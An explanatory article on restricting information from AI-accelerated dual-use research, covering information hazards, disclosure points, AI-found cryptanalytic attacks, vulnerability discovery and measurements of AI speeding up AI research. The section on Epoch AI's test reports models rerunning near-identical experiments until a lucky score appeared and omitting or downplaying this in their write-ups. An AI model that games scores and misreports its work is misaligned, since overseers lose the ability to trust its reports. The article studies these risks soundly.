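# Information restrictions on AI-accelerated research in dual-use fields

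## Dual-use research and the points where information can be restricted

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and serious harm. Cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in encryption and digital signature methods, is a clear example. Engineers who maintain a method need to know its weaknesses so that they can replace it, but a thief or a spy can use the same knowledge to break in. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models, but they withheld the methods. Some physicists made a similar choice in 1939 and 1940, when they stopped publishing on nuclear fission, but AI systems now produce dual-use findings too, and quickly. Information restrictions are the rules, agreements and technical measures that determine who learns of such findings and in how much detail.

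Most of the vocabulary comes from the life sciences. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), defines dual-use research as peaceful research whose knowledge, methods or products somebody could deliberately misuse to endanger people, animals, plants or the environment. It adds that the same principles apply in other sciences. Taken literally, this covers a great deal of ordinary work, since most useful knowledge about disease could also help somebody do harm. Officials therefore have a narrower term, dual-use research of concern, for work that a person could easily turn to harm with little or no modification. Earlier American rules were narrower still. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a guide from the federal agency for health emergencies, describes policies that covered only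 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. In July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the list with an assessment of the work's likely outcome. This can catch risks that nobody thought to list, but it is harder to apply than a list, and two reviewers may well disagree about the same work.

In biology the usual example dates from the early 2010s, when researchers identified mutations that could let a dangerous bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the record of an American workshop, recounts the dispute that followed, in which critics feared that knowledge useful for pandemic preparation could also serve as a blueprint for a weapon. In nuclear physics, uranium fission drives both power stations and bombs.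 For AI the nearest equivalent is a technique that makes a model better at finding flaws in software. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1000%. The software's maintainers can now repair those flaws, but an intruder with the same model can look for copies that nobody has repaired yet.

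### Three kinds of information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general problem the name "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, although that also does plenty of damage. The paper's long list of hazards includes spoiled films and awkward social signals, but three of its entries matter for research.

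A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without such details. The idea that fission could power a bomb was perhaps all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needed, and Bostrom adds that showing something is possible makes others more likely to try to repeat it. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. There are countless ways to do harm and most of them work poorly, so an attacker has to search widely for a good one, and anyone who points out the promising part of the literature shortens that search.

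Secrecy affects data, ideas and attention very differently. In the encryption case, the worked-out attack is data, which its discoverers can keep secret. The claim that a widely used method has a weakness is an idea, which the first public warning reveals. Restricting information may also draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that an adversary who sees somebody trying to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable, and recalls a "rather dull" spy memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. None of this amounts to a case for secrecy, and Bostrom says the paper does not estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

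### Why information is not yet a capability

Someone who has the complete sequence of a virus still needs materials, equipment, money and tacit knowledge to make it. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. *Notes2Skills* (2026), a paper on turning laboratory notebooks into instructions for AI agents, draws on Michael Polanyi and Harry Collins for the point that explicit accounts never fully capture scientific practice. For example, a beginner may read in a protocol that cells must be kept healthy but lack the experience to notice when they are dying.

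The best direct evidence on how high this barrier remains when people can use AI models is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt a set of harmless tasks that together model the production of a virus. Participants received goals but no protocols. Half could use only the internet; the other half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that much of the missing knowledge is learned by watching someone do the work.

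This is good evidence about those models and weaker evidence about today's. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The pooled estimate is a 1.4-fold gain in success on a typical task, with a range from a slight loss to a 2.6-fold gain. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the wider literature and find that AI helps mainly with digital tasks. In one study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biosecurity questions they could answer at a computer. The review also cites an argument that researchers have always overstated the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. Written tests cannot settle whether they have. When the AI company Reflection had novices write plans with its new model, it conceded in its *Beam Model Technical Report*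 (2026) that the exercise did not capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill, troubleshooting, access to materials and equipment, or whether the plans would work.

Fields also differ in how much someone needs beyond information to gain a capability. In biology they need a lot, and in nuclear weapons even more, because they must obtain fissile material. In software they may need almost nothing, since an exploit is itself a program that anyone with a copy can run. An attack on an encryption method may be just as easy to copy and run, or it may need a machine that nobody has built.

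### Research agents and open-weight models

An AI research agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a research task in many steps with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent takes a goal, breaks it into smaller jobs, searches the literature, writes and runs code, checks the results, notices errors, changes the plan and writes up its findings. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes such agents, which may do no physical experiments, from self-driving laboratories, where software chooses and runs physical experiments within a fixed domain. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that also form, test and revise hypotheses. Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes, did this long before language models could.

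In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that as AI agents push the cost of producing hypotheses toward zero, the bottleneck moves to physical testing, which remains slow and expensive. They therefore expect progress to be fastest in fields where a computer can check the answer. Cryptanalysis and software security are largely such fields.

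How much a company can restrict also depends on where the model runs. Most people use the strongest models through an online service that runs on a company's computers. The company can refuse requests, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts, or change the model at short notice. By contrast, anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can then no longer see what people do with the model, users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can take the release back. The warning is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models itself. The framework also lists benefits, including that outsiders can inspect the model and defenders can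 run it on their own machines. It adds that the largest open models still require substantial hardware and expertise to run and retrain, so the danger from those comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A safeguard that exists only inside a company's service therefore delays unrestricted access to a capability by months, unless the capability never reaches an open model.

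### One finding, from question to use

A university group might use a research agent to study published genetic data and find out why a vaccine against a cattle disease has begun to fail. After a few days, the agent might report which change in the virus probably lets it evade the vaccine. Vaccine makers could use the answer to update their product, but somebody who wanted to damage a country's farming could also use it, at least as a starting point.

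The research can be stopped when that question is chosen. A funder can decline to pay for it, the group can drop it, or the company that runs the AI agent can refuse the job. This is the most complete way to restrict information, because a finding that nobody makes cannot leak, though another group with a similar agent may make it next month. It is also the bluntest, since nobody yet knows what the answer will be or how much good it might do. In the United States, the group would probably be free to go ahead. Government policy requires scientists who apply for federal money to declare whether their work could make a biological agent more dangerous, but it does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved.

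Once the group has its answer, it can withhold the finding, or publish the conclusion and withhold the method. Journals have traditionally served as a checkpoint by examining manuscripts for security risks before publication, a process called prepublication review, but this checkpoint is weak. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) says that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of such papers, and that journals do it voluntarily and unevenly. Valda Vinson of the journal *Science* told the National Academies workshop that journals "don't really have a good general solution". Journals also control only one of the ways a computational result can get out. Others identified at the workshop were preprints, code repositories, data portals, conference talks, blogs and social media posts, and a speaker there said that 98 percent of published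 computational studies share their code.

As a middle option between silence and publication, the group could send the full result to the vaccine's manufacturer and to animal health authorities, and tell everyone else only that an update is coming. Software engineers call this coordinated disclosure, in which the people who can fix a flaw hear of it before the public does. Tiered access is an ongoing version, in which people are given different amounts of detail once their identity has been checked. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told the workshop that sharing only with people who have legitimate purposes would be ideal but is extremely difficult in practice.

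If the group eventually publishes, its paper and data become potential training material for AI models. Developers can leave them out, a practice called data exclusion. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, but Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on 110 such viruses. Even so, Casper and colleagues consider training data filtering the hardest safeguard to remove from a model after its release, which is a reason to take it seriously for open-weight models in particular.

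The last point at which information can be restricted is when someone who has read the paper asks a model for help acting on it. Model safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a deployed system from giving that help. Unlike decisions about training data, they can take account of who is asking and why, but they work only while someone other than the user controls the model.

Once the group publishes a paper openly, it can no longer restrict the information. Only the AI developers still can, and neither of their two measures affects a skilled person who reads the paper.

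### Bans on experiments and controls on materials

Suppose the group now wants to build the altered virus to check whether the AI agent was right. In the National Academies workshop's terms, this concerns the conduct of research rather than its dissemination. The US government's policy applies at this point, even when a computer generated the plan. It bars federal funding for work that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to make a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, such as by making a vaccine less effective. Part of the reason for restricting the experiment itself is that a virus that escapes from a laboratory does damage whether or not anyone has published research on it, so secrecy does not protect against accidents. But banning the experiment does not restrict the prediction already on the group's computer.

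Restricting experiments and restricting information overlap. An experiment that never happens yields no results to leak, and the policy counts information hazards among the harms that can bring research within its scope. But the arguments for one often fail for the other, so it matters which one a speaker means by "restricting dangerous research".

Controls on materials apply at another point, when someone tries to turn a design into a physical thing. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a National Academies study of AI in biology, described designs on a computer as hypotheses that become a concern as biological agents only when someone physically produces them. Most people would need to order the DNA from a company that makes it, and the company can check each order against known dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues call this the natural place for a safeguard, but they note that it has a growing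 weakness because AI tools can produce working sequences that look little like the known ones. Screening does not depend on what the customer knows, so it can still work after all attempts to restrict information have failed.

Cryptanalysis has no supplier of that sort. The nearest equivalent is computing power, which Tomašev and colleagues propose as the point at which to enforce tiered access to AI scientists, because these systems need a lot of it. However, carrying out an attack that somebody has already found and written down may need very little computing power.

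## Does AI-accelerated research speed up dangerous capabilities?

The usual worry about AI-accelerated research concerns its pace more than any single finding. The argument is that AI will turn out dangerous knowledge faster than anybody can prepare for it, and it has four premises:

1. AI raises the rate of findings in dual-use fields.
2. Those findings lower the cost of doing harm, and not only the cost of defence.
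3. Findings feed back into tools, training data and further research, so the rate itself rises.
4. Findings arrive faster than people can review them and repair what they expose.

Showing that AI speeds up research isn't enough to support the conclusion, because extra findings that mostly helped defenders would make the world safer. A steady stream of harmful findings would be a serious problem even without feedback to speed it up, but feedback would leave governments and researchers much less time to respond.

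### More findings in cryptanalysis and software, less evidence in biology

Cryptanalysis offers the best-documented cases. NIST, the American standards agency, is choosing new digital signature schemes that even a quantum computer could not break. Browsers use such schemes to check that a website is genuine. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Anthropic set its model Claude Mythos Preview to work on it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model found and checked a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

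The attack relies on a symmetry in the mathematical structure underlying HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but had not established whether an attacker could find one. The new attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover a secret key drops from 2^64 to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. But the designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security, and HAWK would then lose much of its appeal.

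The researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Human input was mostly project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. Several copies of the model read the literature, did the mathematics and ran the computations. One copy rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it.

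Anthropic's other July result concerns AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. AES-128 has ten rounds, and cryptanalysts routinely practise on versions with fewer. The model made the best earlier attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures running time. The main gain came from removing a step in which the attacker had to try 256 possible values. Finding the improvement took about a week and again cost roughly $100,000. The attack has no practical use, because the work it extends assumes that the attacker can make the victim encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. It also does not break the full ten rounds.

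People contributed even less here. A researcher built the software that let the model work alone. At first, the model's output described the task as hopeless because so many experts had already studied AES. The researcher's replies contained encouragement but no cryptography. One included the words "we are not looking for low hanging fruit, we want proper research".

Anthropic sells the model and chose which results to present. It does not give the number of failed attempts, so $100,000 is what a success cost and not the average price of trying. It also reports gains of less than tenfold on three other well-known methods, which suggests that results like the HAWK attack are not yet routine. Still, HAWK is a fair test, since human reviewers had been looking for exactly this sort of weakness for two years. A more recent result is even more striking. On a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for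 small devices, the best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. (The weakened version has 13 rounds and the real one has 24, so users of LEA are not in danger.)

The numbers are larger in software security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single update after a search with the same Anthropic model, according to the security newsletter The CyberWire. Mozilla said that people could have found all of them given more time, so by its account AI only made discovery faster. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 claims that its own model found more than a thousand vulnerabilities during a hacking competition. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, examined the claim and concluded that Qihoo's model was approaching Anthropic's but had not caught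 up. These counts are crude, because a flaw that crashes a browser tab counts the same as one that gives an attacker control of the whole machine, but the increase would still be large even if many of the flaws were minor.

Evidence from laboratory biology supports the premise much less. The randomised trial described earlier found no clear benefit for novices with AI on its main measure. But that trial tested whether beginners could carry out known procedures, so its result doesn't show whether AI helps experts make discoveries. The evidence on discovery comes mostly from computational work. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on that year's International AI Safety Report, lists several examples. Research agents have independently arrived at findings that scientists had made but not published. Researchers have used AI to design a heavily modified virus that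 infects only bacteria. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories.

That last score is surprising given the trial's results, since participants used leading models from about the same period. A model can apparently answer questions about failed experiments better than most virologists, yet give beginners little measurable help in the lab. Perhaps the beginners didn't know what to ask or couldn't describe what they saw.

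### Cheaper attacks and cheaper defence

Faster discovery is harmful only if the findings help attackers more than defenders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (May 2026) analysed the dangers of AI with a formula familiar in national security: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat covers what hostile people want and are able to do, vulnerability covers the weaknesses they can exploit, and consequence is the resulting damage. Discovering a software flaw increases the threat as soon as an attacker learns of it, but reduces vulnerability once somebody repairs it.

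Suppose that AI triples what attackers can do but also lets defenders close four fifths of the vulnerabilities. The risk falls to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times its original level. If defenders close only half of them, the risk rises to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times that level. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we can't tell whether a tool raises or lowers risk just from knowing that it is dual-use. They also leave out timing. The threat can rise in a day, while repairs may take months, and the risk is higher in between than at the start or the end.

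Mozilla makes the best case for optimism. A defender has to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one and can spend months looking for it. This favours attackers when flaws are hard to find. If finding them becomes easy, defenders can look everywhere, and eventually attackers will have no flaws left to use.

This depends on three conditions: the program has few enough flaws for defenders to find them all, the defenders search first, and their repairs reach the people who use the program. Firefox comes close to meeting all three. Mozilla has skilled engineers, sends updates directly to users, and was among the roughly 40 organisations to which Anthropic gave early access. A town's water company with a twenty-year-old control system, whose manufacturer may have gone out of business, probably meets none of them. Making flaws easier to find helps both Mozilla and whoever attacks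 the water company, so it could make well-maintained software safer while making neglected software more dangerous.

Finding a software flaw also costs the same for everyone. A browser maker can afford $100,000, but so can a successful criminal gang, and either can run the same search if it has the same model. The next step is harder for the maker, which has to write a repair that breaks nothing on any machine, while the gang only needs an exploit that works on some machines.

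In cryptanalysis, whether a discovery helps or harms depends largely on when someone finds the weakness. Nobody relies on HAWK yet, so the attack did no damage and may have saved future users from a poor choice. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about it in June, before publication. If someone had found the same attack ten years after HAWK was adopted, a spy could have used it to forge signatures on a large scale. NIST runs long public competitions to find such weaknesses before adoption, and AI makes those competitions more thorough. Methods already in use don't get that benefit, as later discoveries in 2026 showed.

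In biology, how much easier a finding makes it to cause harm depends on who receives it. The trial did not test trained biologists, who already have the tacit knowledge that beginners lack and might benefit more from help with design and analysis. Specialised biological tools are a particular concern because so many are freely available. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* reports that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, that 61.5% of those are fully open source, and that only 3% of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards. The misuse ratings are judgements about what the tools might do and do not measure how anyone has used them.

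### When findings speed up further findings

A standard equation from the economics of growth makes the claim about feedback precise. Let A stand for the stock of knowledge and tools in a field and R for the research effort that people put into it. Then

dA/dt = c·R·A^φ

The left side is the speed at which the stock grows, and c is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as the microscope did in biology. If φ is negative, researchers have already made the easy discoveries and each new one takes more work.

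Ordinarily R grows when somebody hires more researchers or buys more equipment. But if the stock A includes AI systems that do research, then R also grows because A does. Let R grow as A^β, so that a 1% improvement in A adds about β% to the research effort. Putting this into the equation, and letting c absorb any constant, gives

dA/dt = c·A^(φ+β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, the equivalent of an interest rate:

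(dA/dt)/A = c·A^(φ+β−1)

If φ + β is less than 1, the exponent on the right is negative, so the growth rate falls as A rises. Knowledge still accumulates, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If φ + β equals 1, the growth rate stays at c, and growth is exponential. If φ + β is greater than 1, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is faster than exponential.

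For example, if φ + β = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the previous one. If the first takes a year, A becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so at some point chips, electricity or good ideas must run short and the equation must stop applying, but we can't calculate when from the equation itself.

Below the threshold, feedback can still speed up a field without causing an explosion. Suppose the human contribution to research effort grows at a steady rate of n per year. The growth rate of A then settles at n/(1 − φ − β). With n = 5% and φ = 0, A grows 5% a year without feedback, 10% with β = 0.5, and 25% with β = 0.8, five times the rate without it.

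The values of φ and β surely differ between fields. If a program gets no new code, each repaired flaw leaves fewer to find, which makes φ negative, but in practice programmers keep adding code. In cryptanalysis, a published attack can provide a technique that works on other schemes, but the HAWK attack applies only to HAWK. So for AI-assisted cryptanalysis and biology to accelerate on their own, most of the feedback will probably have to come from AI research, which improves the models that every other field uses. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a small example of improvement spreading this way, in which an AI system rewrote a piece of code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, and beat the best human versions by more than 15%. A single gain of this size is useful but far short of a growth rate that keeps rising.

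### Measurements of AI's effect on AI research

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

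Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The conclusion also relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the doubling but concedes that the public models alone would be consistent with one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace.

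That alternative matters for the equation because a good new tool can double the rate of progress once without raising it further, while growth faster than exponential requires the rate to keep rising as the models improve. One year of doubled speed is consistent with both. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is a reason to take the worry seriously, but Anthropic also redacted details of the bottlenecks.

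Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers must work roughly ten times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on both better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments, which use computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, and only labour increases, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's estimate is higher to allow for the easy ideas that researchers have already used up.

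Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is consistent with the tenfold figure. But such reports are weak evidence. Reviewing one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports in May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra also calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. Even if it is right, the calculation partly supports sceptics, because it implies that ten times the labour only doubles the pace, which greatly weakens the feedback loop.

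Two tests from October measured more closely what AI can do alone. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The models could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, ran the experiments on a single graphics chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the benchmark. A model that matched that attempt's score with half the computing time had a "compute multiplier" of 2.

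Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a multiplier of 2.3, although the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results is improving much more slowly than the speed at which they reach good ones. If one ignores how much computing time the models used, their scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

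Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. The models had tuned, combined or adapted known methods, and none had invented a component absent from the literature. The human experts hadn't either, so this may reflect the 40-hour exercises more than the AI. The researchers then hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, which is closer to real research, where there is no reliable score to consult. The multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with only four problems the drop could be due to chance.

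*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task set by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time to invent a better way of refining a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got a better score by luck, and their write-ups mentioned this only in passing or left it out. Newer models that had probably seen the paper still failed to match the human method.

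The Epoch AI test is demanding because it compares a few attempts by AI with one human idea that succeeded. Many human teams presumably tried to improve on the same baseline and published nothing. The test also covers only one invention, but its result is consistent with METR's latest tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential progress on some tasks, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

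The evidence for feedback is real but incomplete. AI is very good at improving a score that a computer can calculate, but people still supply most of the new directions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that many tests of automated AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts of runaway progress in AI, but it is less reassuring about cryptanalysis and software security, where such tasks are a large part of the work.

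### The slowest step

The most common objection to all forecasts of acceleration is that research has many steps and AI speeds up only some of them. Suppose that AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

The first term in the denominator is the time still taken by the work that AI doesn't speed up, and the second is the time taken by the work that it does. If k = 10 and p = 0.5, a 100-day project takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, so S is 1.8. If p = 0.9, it takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, so S is 5.3. Even if AI were infinitely fast, S could not exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second.

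Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, uses similar reasoning about programming. A company that writes code much faster can test more product ideas, but it may not find good ones any more often. If everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. The formula treats the mix of work as fixed, but people tend to do more of whatever has become easier. A researcher who can run ten experiments with the effort one used to take may not need to think as hard about which one to run.

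Estimating p is difficult. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Getting from those ratings to p would also require knowing how much time researchers spent on each task before automation. p will also change. With k = 10, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 raises S from 5.3 to 9.2, so the last few manual steps have a large effect on S. The objection therefore weakens as automation advances, from strong when people still do half of the work to weak when they do a hundredth of it.

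The AES attack is a good example of a bottleneck that moves. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers at Anthropic then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Suppose that human cryptanalysts would have needed 36 weeks to find it and four to check it. With AI the job takes five weeks instead of 40, which is eight times faster. But checking now takes up four fifths of the time, and instant discovery would save only one more week. (The two researchers were not cryptographers and had to learn the field as they went. Experts would presumably have been quicker.)

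Unfortunately, slow verification holds back cryptanalysis research more than it holds back misuse, because the attacks that matter most, those that work in practice, are the easiest to check. The AES result was hard to check because nobody can run the attack. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because it runs from beginning to end on a computer. For the weakened LEA cipher, Anthropic's researchers could pick a random key and see whether the attack recovered it. Someone who wants to steal data can also test an attack by running it, and doesn't need a proof that would satisfy a journal.

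Biology is harder to speed up because researchers have to test their results in physical experiments. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite great advances in computer-aided design. Simulations help researchers discard bad ideas but often fail to match reality, and AI agents are good at exploiting the errors in them. These limits slow both harmful and useful work, though perhaps not equally. A new vaccine needs trials in volunteers and a regulator's approval before general use, while a person who intends harm can skip both.

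Robots may eventually ease the bottleneck. Eve, a robot that King discusses, combined drug screening with machine learning a decade ago, so that each set of results determined the next experiments. King argues that people can already automate the individual components of science and that the remaining problem is joining them. How soon someone solves that problem will largely determine p for biology.

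### Review and repair

After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is, write a repair, test it and get people to install it. If AI finds 300 flaws a month in a company's products and the company's engineers can repair 200, then 1,200 known flaws remain unrepaired after a year. The engineers would repair the worst flaws first, but they can do that only if somebody has had time to identify them.

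Anthropic says that models now find so many bugs that the people who sort, verify and fix them are struggling to keep up. It expects the same to happen soon in academic cryptography. Anthropic has an interest in impressing readers with its models, but it gains little by admitting that people are struggling to process their output. Unreliable output adds to reviewers' workload, because a worthless finding can take as long to review as a real one. In the Epoch AI test, researchers had to examine every result themselves because the models' own accounts were misleading.

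Mozilla's 271 repairs in one update show that a capable organisation can keep up with the discovery of vulnerabilities, at least for a while. AI is good at programming, so writing repairs may speed up as much as discovery has. But installing them often involves problems other than programming. A hospital may have to take a scanner out of use, and the manager of a small business may not know that the vulnerable device exists.

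Patches can also be installed too late. The CyberWire describes an attack on Cisco security devices through two flaws that Cisco patched in September. Investigators found the attackers' malware in the network of an American federal agency. The malware can survive the patch, so a device infected before its owner installed the patch could remain compromised afterwards. When flaws are discovered faster but patches aren't installed faster, more devices are likely to be infected before they are patched and to stay compromised.

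Encryption has a similar problem. NIST could drop HAWK with little disruption because nobody depends on it, but replacing a method built into millions of devices takes years. The replacement also protects only new messages. An eavesdropper who recorded the old ones can read them once an attack on the old method becomes practical.

### Fields where the argument is strongest and weakest

The argument is strongest in software security. AI has clearly increased the number of vulnerabilities found, and a working exploit needs no laboratory and can be tested on a computer in seconds. Many owners of vulnerable equipment patch it late or never. Mozilla may well be right about Firefox, but much of the world's software has no comparable maintainer. The argument hardly depends on feedback here, since the current rate of discovery already strains the people who make the repairs.

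Cryptanalysis is a close second. The July results harmed nobody, and AI review of new cryptographic methods before their adoption is almost entirely good. The danger comes from attacks on methods that people already use. These methods are far fewer than programs, so practical attacks on them should be rarer than software flaws, but a single attack could expose an enormous number of people at once.

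AI research is harder to classify. It has the best evidence of acceleration and the most plausible feedback, but a better training method hurts nobody until someone uses the resulting model harmfully. It matters to the argument mostly indirectly, because of how quickly it improves research tools in other fields. Nobody has shown that φ + β exceeds 1, and AI's failure so far to produce new methods of its own is some evidence that the sum doesn't yet.

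The argument is weakest for nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is fissile material, not knowledge. It is also weak for now in laboratory biology, but the best evidence there comes from beginners using models that are more than a year old. A trial of current models with trained biologists would be far more informative. If it found a large effect, biology would become the most worrying field, because drugs and vaccines take much longer to produce than software patches.

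## When withholding a finding reduces harm

Publishing a dangerous finding informs both attackers and defenders, so withholding it reduces harm only if publication would have helped attackers more. The discoverers can still share the finding privately with people they choose. The secrecy also has to last long enough to matter, which is harder when other people have AI models that could make the same discovery.

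### Who gains more from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide whether publishing AI research favours attackers or defenders. Most of these factors apply to any field.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Some are skilled enough to make the discovery themselves, or know someone who would share it. Others couldn't use the finding even after reading the paper. Publication makes the most difference to the people in between, who can apply the finding but couldn't have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability, and its width depends on the finding. Publication helps even very capable attackers if only a handful of scientists could have had the insight, and it helps people with almost no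 skill if the paper includes working exploit code.

AI probably lowers the skill level of the attackers whom withholding a finding can stop. A model that can explain a paper and write the missing code lets more low-skilled people use the paper, while highly skilled attackers with a research agent may no longer need it. If so, withholding will increasingly protect against amateurs and do less against governments and well-funded gangs.

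Defenders gain from publication if they didn't already know about the problem and can do something about it. Publication may alert them or bring in more people to look for a solution. But for defenders to benefit, an effective solution has to exist, and somebody has to get it to everyone who needs it at a tolerable cost.

Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and many programs install patches automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, since this is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore see a reasonable argument for publishing software flaws, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

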